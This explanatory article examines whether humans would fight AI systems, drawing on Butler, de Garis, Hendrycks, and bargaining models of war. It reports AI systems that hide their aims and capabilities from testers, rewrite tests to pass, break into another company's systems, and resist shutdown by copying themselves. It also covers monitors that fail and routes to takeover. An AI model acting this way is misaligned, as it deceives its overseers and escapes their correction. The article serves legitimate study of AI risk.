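# Competition between humans and AI systems, and whether an AI race would push people to act against perceived threats

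## What is claimed about competition between humans and AI systems?

Competition between humans and AI systems is a topic in AI safety and the study of war, covering what people would do if machines came to rival them in intelligence and power, and in particular whether they would fight. The claim is roughly that once AI systems threaten human survival, people will compete with them, resist them or attack whoever is building them. It is also claimed that an AI race, in which each developer or state speeds up because it fears another will get there first, will push people harder toward such action. Writers have made versions of this claim since the nineteenth century, but the conflicts they describe are quite different.

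Claims about competition in AI tend to conflate three contests. The first is between humans and AI systems, over resources or control. The second is between developers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it advertised that the model scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The third is between states. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project to reach human-level AI first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat this recommendation as part of an American story about a race with China, and they doubt that China is racing.

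Fear about one competition can lead people to act in another. Someone who fears AI systems may attack a company that builds them, and a government that fears a rival state may build its own AI systems faster. Evidence that firms race hard is therefore little help in predicting whether people would use violence against AI.

It is unclear whether a conflict between humans and AI systems would have two sides. The philosopher Simon Goldstein addresses this question in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which also applies a bargaining model of war to such a conflict. He considers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain with humans. Goldstein gives two replies to the objection that AI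 systems have no government to lead them into a war. They might build up collective action in stages, first going on strike at the companies that employ them and later pooling funds and protecting one another. Or they might fight without a government, as rebels do in civil wars. He presents these as possibilities, and they may be a long way off.

### Butler's war on machines and de Garis's war among humans

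Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made an early and much-cited call to fight machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery, arguing that machines descend from simpler machines and that usefulness to man does for them what natural selection does for animals. He gave the example of the watch, which descends from the large clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. He also argued that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power will serve machines as intellect has served humans.

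The future Butler drew from this is oddly mild. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better than before, because machines would still depend on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Butler still ended by demanding "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He added that if readers thought this impossible, it only proved that their servitude had begun.

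Butler describes a contest between humans and machines, but his machines keep people alive and comfortable. He complains that humans would lose first place, and does not describe the threat to survival on which the modern claim rests. He also seems not to have meant the argument seriously. He later worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon*, and in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun", to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. He was also apologising to Darwin, whose work critics thought he had mocked, and this may have affected his account. The 1863 letter shows that the idea is old, but gives no reason to think that anyone would act on it.

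In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, asked whether humans or "artilects", his word for artificial intellects, would be the dominant species. His book *The Artilect War* followed in 2005, and he later condensed it into a paper of the same title. He expected humanity to split into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines; "Terrans", who want to prevent this; and "Cyborgs", who want to become such machines by adding parts to their own brains.

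In the engineering half of his forecast, de Garis expected hand-held devices to store one bit on each atom by about 2020, which has not happened. Such a device would process 10^40 bits per second, a trillion trillion times his estimate of 10^16 for the human brain. He based that estimate on 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections, and each connection signalling about ten times a second. Processing speed is also a poor measure of intelligence, as de Garis partly conceded when he noted that the supercomputers of his day came close to the brain's rate but were nowhere near intelligent.

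De Garis's account of why people would fight does not depend on those numbers. Terrans believe that artilects, once far enough ahead, might exterminate humanity as a pest, and that it will be too late to resist once the artilects exist. They therefore have to strike before then, and the people they can attack are the Cosmists and Cyborgs. Killing some millions of them looks acceptable to a Terran if it saves billions. Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they arm themselves. De Garis imagined the conflict developing in stages: household robots that get smarter every year, political parties that form around the question, the assassination of company heads and arson at robot factories, an attempted coup and purge, and finally a war with billions dead.

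De Garis therefore predicts a war among humans. It does not fit any of the three contests well, because the fighting is between builders and opponents, wherever they live. The motive is fear of the machines, while rivalry between states keeps the building going. He argued that neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could let the other get ahead. He predicted billions of deaths by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is very little evidence for such a forecast. He also asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He took the nearly even split as a sign that the conflict would be bitter. But he also reported that most people, himself included, felt strongly pulled both ways, and such ambivalent people seem unlikely to organise a purge.

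### What the machines are, and what people forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. An example would be a single system that could do the work of a bookkeeper, a programmer and a translator about as well as the people it replaced. Definitions vary somewhat. Rendall and colleagues require AI to match the most competent humans, while Goldstein requires AI that can replace human labour across a wide range of the economy. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify because it can only play chess, but a system that planned better than any general and argued better than any lawyer would come closer.

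Superintelligence is still a forecast in late 2026, though a few researchers think AGI has arrived. The evidence from real work is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and that people are still central to the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Progress inside the laboratories may be speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment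 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, a coding agent rewarded whenever its program passes the tests might learn to rewrite the tests. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways misalignment can arise. Designers may state the objective badly, so that the system does what they wrote instead of what they meant. Or the system may behave perfectly in training for reasons nobody can see, since many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in new conditions. Leading systems can also often tell when someone is testing them, which adds to the problem. As evidence that systems already break rules in pursuit of reward, Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in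 which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

None of this requires malice or consciousness. Rendall and colleagues use Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer who floods an anthill for a hydroelectric project without any hostility toward ants.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. This would happen, for example, if a system copied itself onto computers its makers could not find. Most misalignment is far less severe. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, one of Goldstein's examples, began to post racist messages in 2016, and the company took it offline. Rendall and colleagues think that trying to shut down a superintelligence would fail. A shutdown would defeat almost any goal it might have, so it would have reason to spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running. That seems right if someone builds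 a system able to do these things, but how soon that will happen is a separate question.

### Advantage and attack

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The holder could be a state, a company, or an AI system that has escaped human control. A state would have such a lead if its AI could find all of an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, allowing it to disarm that enemy in a single strike. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from doing this. But a rival might act out of fear of such a lead even if it is unattainable.

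In a security dilemma, steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. For example, if one country builds a missile shield, its neighbour's missiles deter less, so the neighbour builds more. Rendall and colleagues see the same dilemma between humans and AI. People who fear that a system will gain the upper hand prepare to shut it down, and the system anticipates this. Each may then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

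A preventive attack aims to stop a threat that the attacker expects to grow later. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. A preventive attacker relies on a forecast, often years ahead, and could wait for better information. A preemptive attack aims to stop an enemy strike that the attacker believes is imminent, with no time left to wait. Israel described its strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 this way, though historians still argue over how imminent an Egyptian attack was. De Garis's Terrans plan a preventive attack, since the artilects they fear do not exist yet. Once the Cosmists arm in reply, each camp also has a preemptive motive to attack the other.

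### The prisoner's dilemma

Explanations of why people would keep building something they fear usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which two players would both do better if both held back, but neither does. In the original story, the police question two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for betraying the other. In the general form, each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other has chosen. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with player A's result first.

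| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. This can happen even if neither player is stupid or wicked, and talking beforehand does not help unless they can make binding promises.

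The result depends on the order of the payoffs, and small changes give a different game. If joint defection is the worst outcome for everybody, so that the 2s and 1s change places, the game is called chicken, and a player who is sure the other will defect does better to give way. If joint cooperation beats even a successful betrayal, so that the 4s and 3s change places, the game is a stag hunt. Two players who trust each other can then both hold back safely, and the danger is mistrust. Many security dilemmas resemble the stag hunt. A government may therefore well be in a prisoner's dilemma if it expects to win an AI race or to survive coming second, but not if it expects the race to end in human extinction.

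Players who expect to meet again, with no known final round, can sustain cooperation by punishing defections in later rounds. This works less well in a race for a decisive strategic advantage, because the loser may have no later round in which to punish the winner.

### The claim in five steps

With these terms in hand, the claim comes apart into five steps:

1. AI threatens human survival.
2. People perceive the threat.
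3. Acting against it looks better to them than waiting.
4. They are able to act.
5. The race strengthens the urge to act more than it weakens it.

If the first four steps hold, people would resist AI to some extent with or without a race. Only the fifth step concerns the effect of a race. Five likely steps can also be unlikely to all hold. If each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33 percent.

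People might not respond to a real threat from AI, because a misaligned system would have reason to hide its aims and because, as Rendall and colleagues expect, policymakers with no experience of superintelligence would dismiss it as science fiction. People might also fight a threat that does not exist. Their behaviour depends on the threat they perceive, but judging whether that behaviour is wise requires knowing about the actual threat, on which experts are divided. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in the same year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

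If de Garis is right that the window for action is closing, an attack becomes less likely to succeed each year, which is a reason not to wait. But an attack does certain and immediate damage, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never come. A person could also accept Butler's forecast that machines will be kind to humans and see no reason to fight. The ability to act also differs between actors. A lone arsonist can burn a building without slowing an industry. A state has far greater means, but the two countries leading AI development both have nuclear weapons, which makes the idea of attacking either one frightening.

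The last step is the hardest to settle by argument, because a race could make people either more or less likely to act against AI. It leaves less time for safety work, which gives people more to fear from the machines, but it also gives them a rival to fear. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Someone who thinks that way can believe the machines are dangerous and still want their own country to build them first.

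## Does competition favour AI systems over people?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, presents a more careful version of Butler's idea that machines evolve. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries will act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals, and that the systems that spread furthest will tend to be selfish. If he is right, people could lose out to AI systems without anyone fighting or intending to build a hostile machine.

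### How selection could act on AI systems

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions do not require genes, so they can also hold for languages or web browsers. They seem to hold for AI. Companies and armed forces want agents for different jobs and give them different goals and restrictions. Developers reuse much of the code, data and methods from one model in the next, and they imitate their rivals' successes, so traits carry over. Buyers drop products that perform badly and run more copies of those that perform well.

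A trait that gives AI agents a small advantage can spread to nearly all of them. Suppose that 1 percent of agents have the trait and multiply 10 percent faster than the rest in each generation. They make up about 54 percent of all agents after 50 generations and more than 99 percent after 100. A hundred human generations take well over two thousand years, but Hendrycks thinks many generations of AI could pass within minutes.

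He uses "selfish behaviour" to mean behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. One of his examples compares two restrictions that a company might put on an agent, "don't break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent with the looser restriction can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when doing so is profitable and goes unnoticed. It will therefore earn slightly more on average, and other companies will copy it. Likewise, an agent that has become part of a company's daily operations is expensive to switch off, so it will tend to outlast one that is easy to remove.

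Evolution also produces cooperation. Vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, and worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons for cooperation would protect people. Animals help those who can return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable machine. Animals also help their relatives, and AI systems resemble one another much more than they resemble us.

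Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could read the rules inside Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers have since moved to systems that learn by themselves and that nobody fully understands, because these perform better. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that the resulting systems become selfish.

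### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think the conditions are too loose to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet most dogs are friendly, because breeders do not let dogs that attack people reproduce. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but when an owner does the selecting, it produces whatever the owner wants. Butler feared that machines would treat people as people treat dogs, whereas Boudry and Friederich compare the machines to the dogs.

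They also list other differences between AI development and evolution in the wild. Engineers make large, planned changes, whereas mutations are mostly small and random. Good ideas spread between companies, so AI systems do not form separate family lines as species do.

In *The Selfish Machine*, his own account of the joint paper, Boudry (2025) uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because many choose their own mates. AI systems clearly meet it, because people decide which models to develop and release. He adds that fierce competition can make products safer. Airlines compete hard for passengers who want to arrive alive, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Rival governments also have an interest in safety, because none of them wants a weapon that attacks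 its owner.

The airline comparison is weaker than it looks. Passengers have an obvious reason to avoid a dangerous airline, and crashes make the news. AI, however, could harm people who never bought the product, and the harm might take years to appear.

Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that breeders can act only "on external and visible characters", which raises a deeper problem. Developers can likewise select only for behaviour they observe, and a misaligned system may behave well whenever somebody is testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI had agents that broke into other companies' systems, which it presumably did not want. Boudry and Friederich also set aside the argument that a system with almost any goal would resist shutdown. That argument does not depend on evolution, and it would stand even if they were right about everything else.

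The dispute has continued in 2026. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which took part in the work, warns that selecting for greater cognitive capacity may erode human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that today's methods are still domestication, because people set the benchmarks and choose which versions to keep. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* agrees with him. It expects that selecting AI for usefulness will produce systems that flatter people rather than try to conquer them, though the flattery may reinforce unstable people's delusions.

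The two sides partly agree. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent systems would be very dangerous if they went "feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which treats harmful evolution as a serious concern, accepts that people will at least initially decide which systems get computing power. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long people will keep that control and how well they will use it.

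In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) concludes that misaligned AI systems spread whenever the average penalty they face is smaller than the share of resources that aligned systems give up. Suppose that an aligned system leaves 20 percent of its resources to people, while a misaligned one keeps everything and so has more to grow with. If monitors catch the misaligned system half of the time and take away 30 percent of its resources, it loses 15 percent on average and still spreads. If they took away 50 percent instead, it would lose 25 percent on average and die out.

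Developers may want AI systems to do the monitoring, and a misaligned monitor might not catch any misaligned systems. If so, with the heavier penalty in this example, misaligned systems die out if they start below 20 percent of the population but take over if they start above it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related result with a different model, in which AI systems reproduce only if people reward them. If people target those rewards too inaccurately, selection favours systems with no alignment at all.

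On present evidence Boudry's description fits better, because people still decide which systems to train, copy and retire. But domestication takes continuous effort, and Hendrycks plausibly argues that people might relax that effort because supervision costs money and competitors who do without it gain an advantage.

### Losing influence without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improves slowly and no AI system is selfish or plots to seize power.

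The argument starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people, which matters more than it seems to. Somebody can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the buyer has earned money by working too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed around 60 percent for over a century.

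If AI systems did nearly all the work, most income would no longer go to workers. A strike would achieve little if the employer could switch to AI. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. There is some evidence for this. Mohseni notes that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Even those states still need people to serve as soldiers and police, but AI might replace them too.

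Kulveit and colleagues do not expect politics to correct the problem automatically. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Firms would also stop training people for jobs they expected AI to take over, which would make the switch more necessary when it came.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero, and they may not notice the change because of the general prosperity. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy looks wealthy. They think this could end in human extinction.

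This argument is about how competition could favour AI systems, and it includes no dates. Labour's share of income has survived a century of automation, which suggests that new work tends to appear. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may take over the more complex work that people moved into. That is plausible, but it depends on AI becoming good enough to do that work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. People could also live on shares or public payments instead of wages, but their income would then depend on laws that they might have less power to defend.

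### Two firms and one danger

A made-up example shows how the pressure works on a single company. Alder and Birch each settle a million claims a year for insurers. People make every decision at both companies. Each claim costs $9 to settle, and the insurer pays $10, so each company makes a profit of $1 million a year.

Letting an AI system decide would cut the cost to $6. If only Birch does this, it can lower its price to $8 and earn $2 million. Alder has to match that price to keep its customers, and loses $1 million. If both companies let AI decide, competition lowers the price to $6.50 and each earns $500,000. The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars, with Alder's first.

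| | Birch keeps people in charge | Birch hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps people in charge** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alder hands over to AI** | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies hand over and end up with less than they had at the start.

Now suppose that each handover creates a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an accident that costs the public $10 billion. The expected cost is $10 million a year, far more than the $3 million that the company saves on claims. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If Alder is worth $20 million, its expected loss is only $20,000 a year, compared with the $1.5 million a year it gains by following Birch.

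Alder might be able to keep human decisions if customers would pay more for them. If insurers would pay $9.50 for a human decision while Birch charged $8, Alder would earn as much by keeping people as by following Birch and handing decisions to AI. Boudry sees roughly this mechanism in aviation, and it works best when the buyers are also the people in danger. A law requiring human decisions at both companies would also work, if it covered foreign competitors too. The managers of both companies might support such a law, since each company would earn twice as much as it would if both handed decisions to AI.

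Alder is under survival pressure, a situation in which a person, firm or state that does not adapt is destroyed or displaced. Birch threatens Alder this year, and the remedy is to use more AI. Survival pressure therefore pushes Alder toward adoption, whereas the claim that people will fight AI once it threatens their survival tends to assume that such pressure leads to resistance. Alder's managers could be convinced that AI endangers everybody and still make the same choice, because holding back would ruin their company while barely reducing the overall danger. A defence ministry might reason the same way if a rival's AI could plan an attack in minutes and its own officers needed hours.

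Workers who lose their jobs could still resist, because they do not share in Birch's profits and may see the matter differently from its managers. But they may also have lost the power to strike.

### What people could still bargain with

How people would fare against far stronger AI systems depends partly on what those systems would still want from them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that even a predatory superintelligence would usually have reason to leave people part of what they produce. He draws on research into how dictators and bandits treat people who cannot resist them. His hypothetical AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible, but people own the zinc it needs.

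If a government can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI prefers to buy the zinc. Thompson then considers what happens as people lose their protections one at a time. When the AI is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it steals less so that they will stay. When they cannot leave either, it taxes them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything produce little.

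The AI's choice between taxing and looting depends on its patience. It taxes if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where S is what it gets by taking everything this year, T is the yearly tax, and s is the little it can take in each later year from people who have given up. Its patience is δ, the value today of one unit of zinc next year. Suppose that S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI then taxes if δ is at least two-thirds. At a δ of 0.9, taxing people forever is worth 400 to it and looting them is worth only 190.

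Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might do better by trading, because people could produce just enough to live on until it paid in advance for more. It could not steal goods that nobody had produced, such as zinc that was still unmined. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape and that cares little about the future. He therefore warns that making AI systems short-sighted, which some safety researchers favour because such systems may seek less power, could backfire.

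Avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery, where a patient AI would pay for its slaves' food and healthcare to the extent that this raised their output.

Mohseni uses a higher standard: whether people would be at least as well off as they were before AI. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help. If the AI does not care about people, it will give them at most the remaining fraction, 1 − θ, because their cooperation is worth no more than that to it. A deal that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if 1 − θ is larger than both the share of resources people need to match their old standard of living and the share needed to keep human labour and infrastructure going.

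People may need a fairly small share of resources, because AI can also make resources more productive in human hands. In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, if AI makes resources four times as productive, people need a quarter of them to be as well off as before. An AI that could produce alone 60 percent of what it could produce with people would give up as much as 40 percent of the resources, so a deal is possible. If it could produce 80 percent alone, it would give up at most 20 percent, which is less than the quarter people need. More raw capability does not change this condition for a deal, because it raises the AI's output alone and its output with people in the same proportion.

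People may do badly out of a deal even when one is possible. Suppose they need only a tenth of the resources to keep working. An AI with a very strong bargaining position would offer them just that tenth, provided that a breakdown in the relationship would leave them no better off. In the same example, this gives them about half of their earlier welfare, even though the AI still depends on them.

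Since the two standards differ, both models could describe the same world. An AI might tax people lightly enough to keep them producing and still leave them much poorer than they were before AI. The models conflict mainly over what happens when the AI no longer needs people.

In Thompson's model, the AI always loses valuable future income by looting. He defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave work to somebody less skilled if your own time has better uses. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc and still prefer to design spacecraft. But people also occupy land and use energy. Suppose that in the earlier example the AI could remove the people and run the mines itself for 50 a year. Looting would bring 100 this year and 50 in every later year, while taxation would bring 40 a year. Looting would be the better choice however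 patient the AI was. Thompson rules this case out by assuming that the yearly tax is worth more than anything the AI can get after looting.

He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He suggests that it would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit the damage it did to them by accident. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI needs nothing from them.

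Mohseni compares this situation to that of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The animals could still pull a plough, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Some scholars propose legal rights for AI systems as a way to keep the peace. This proposal has the same problem, because an AI has reason to honour its contracts with people only while it gains from trading with them.

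Mohseni finds that once the AI is fully independent, people need either enough power to damage it or an AI whose goals give enough weight to human welfare. In the example above, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. Without that power, the minimum weight in the same example, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.28 for an AI with a capability of 1, 0.80 for a capability of 10, and 0.98 for a capability of 100. The exact figures depend on the units, and the rise toward 1 depends on the assumption that the AI's demand for resources grows without limit compared with human needs.

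That assumption may be false, because an AI with modest goals might get everything it wanted without taking what people have. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep their old standard of living. He also assumes, without proving it, that AI systems will become more independent of people as they become more capable. They could keep depending on people if new tasks for people keep appearing. At present AI systems rely on people for chips, electricity and much else, so people still have a lot of leverage.

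That leverage is very uneven. If the AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, they will undercut one another until none of them gains anything from the deal. Only groups that control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips, can demand more. These groups are probably best able to restrain AI, but they also profit from selling to the companies that build it.

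## When would humans and AI systems have reason to strike first?

War kills people and destroys property, so some settlement should nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting would. In 1995 James Fearon argued that wars happen anyway because the two sides may disagree about who would win, or may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein, in a paper published in AI and Society in July 2025, applies this explanation to humans and AI systems and expects both problems to be unusually severe between them.

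### The deals both sides prefer to war

In the bargaining model, humanity and an AI side dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, humanity wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to humanity on average, and humanity should accept any share at least that large. War is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to the AI side, which should accept any division that leaves humanity at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

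If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, fighting is worth 0.4 to each side. Humanity accepts 0.4 or more, and the AI side lets humanity have up to 0.6, so neither side gains by fighting if humanity's share is between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range always equals d, the fraction that war destroys, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

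In this model, a side that holds more than its power justifies may have to give up a lot to keep the peace. If humanity owned 95 percent of the pot but had only even odds of winning a war, the AI side would gain by fighting unless people handed over at least another 35 percent of the pot. People would have to make these concessions because AI systems had grown stronger, whatever people thought of the systems' moral claims.

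Goldstein recognises that the model is of little use when AI systems are far stronger than humans. If humanity had a 1 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 percent of what was at stake, a range of deals would still exist in theory, but they would leave people with between 1 and 2 percent. Anything more would depend on what the AI still wanted from them.

Goldstein assumes that both sides act rationally, and he leaves out the motives of particular leaders and interest groups. He calls this a worst-case analysis because war can follow even if both sides choose their best strategies. The label is odd, since foolish or selfish leaders could start wars that the model rules out. Goldstein himself mentions that a government could blame AI systems for unemployment and attack them to distract the public. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falklands in 1982 as a similar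 distraction.

### Disagreement about who would win

The calculation changes if the two sides estimate the odds differently. Suppose humanity puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and the AI side puts its own at 0.7. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, fighting looks worth 0.64 to humanity and 0.56 to the AI side. Together they want at least 1.2 from a pot of 1, so no split satisfies both.

Smaller disagreements may not prevent a deal. If each side put its own chance of winning at 0.6, each would want at least 0.48, so both would still accept an even split. With the same losses from war, a deal is possible as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 1.25.

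Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds of winning a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to estimate. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. Nobody has fought such a war before, and much of it might be fought on computer networks. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on machines. An AI system's behaviour in tests is also a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

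But two sides that know very little about the odds might both guess 50 percent, and then they could make a deal. Goldstein recognises this and gives reasons to expect the guesses to differ. One is that AI systems might analyse evidence in ways that people do not. This is speculative, and systems that learn from human writing might well reach similar forecasts. He argues more convincingly that people may be overconfident. If they think of AI systems as obedient tools, they may never consider that humans could lose. If people put their chance of winning at 1, they want at least 0.8 of the pot, and the AI side will settle for the rest only if it puts its own chance at 0.25 or less.

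Each side also has reason to bluff, and bluffs work better when nobody can check them. An AI system might exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide its strength to avoid looking dangerous and being shut down. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games involving AI. Better tests seem the most practical of these, though a system could also hide its abilities during testing.

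### When one side is getting stronger

A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a conflict. It can cause a war even if both sides know the odds exactly.

In a simple model, humanity and an AI side divide a pot of 1 in each of two rounds. If they fight in the first round, the winner keeps both pots, less the fifth that the war destroys. Humanity's chance of winning is 0.9 in the first round and will fall to 0.1 in the second. Fighting at once is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humanity. If humanity keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole pot in the first round and 0.28 in the second, because the AI side will by then be strong and will fight rather than leave it more. Peace is worth at most 1.28, so humanity does better to attack in the first round.

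This war is worth only 0.16 to the AI side, which would rather give up part of the two pots than fight. If it gave humanity 1.5 of the two pots and kept 0.5, both would do better than by fighting. But humanity would have to receive part of its share in the second round, when the AI side could refuse to hand it over and win a war over it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

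A smaller shift need not lead to war. If humanity's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 to 0.2, an early war is worth 1.12 to humanity, less than the 1.36 it would get from the best possible peace.

The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational opponents may still be able to bargain if power shifts gradually. Adding a third round to the example, with another pot of 1, shows why. If humanity's chance of winning a war drops from 0.9 straight to 0.1 and stays there, war at the start is worth 2.16 to humanity and the best peace is worth 1.56. If its chance is 0.5 in the second round and reaches 0.1 only in the third, the best peace is worth 2.20, slightly more than war. This is because the AI side is still weak enough in the second round to accept a deal that gives humanity most of that round's pot.

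Goldstein expects AI systems to become much more powerful, possibly in jumps. More data and computing power have improved these systems fairly predictably, some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew larger, and AI may increasingly help to improve AI systems. METR's estimate of recent progress fits this expectation. But the model depends on the chance of winning a war, and an AI system that gets better at programming does not necessarily get better at winning wars.

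The reasoning resembles that of de Garis's Terrans. It also shows why the two sides would have different motives for striking first. Humanity's motive is preventive, because it expects to be weaker later. The AI side would rather wait, because its relative power grows over time. It has a reason to attack early only if it expects humanity to attack, so its motive is preemptive.

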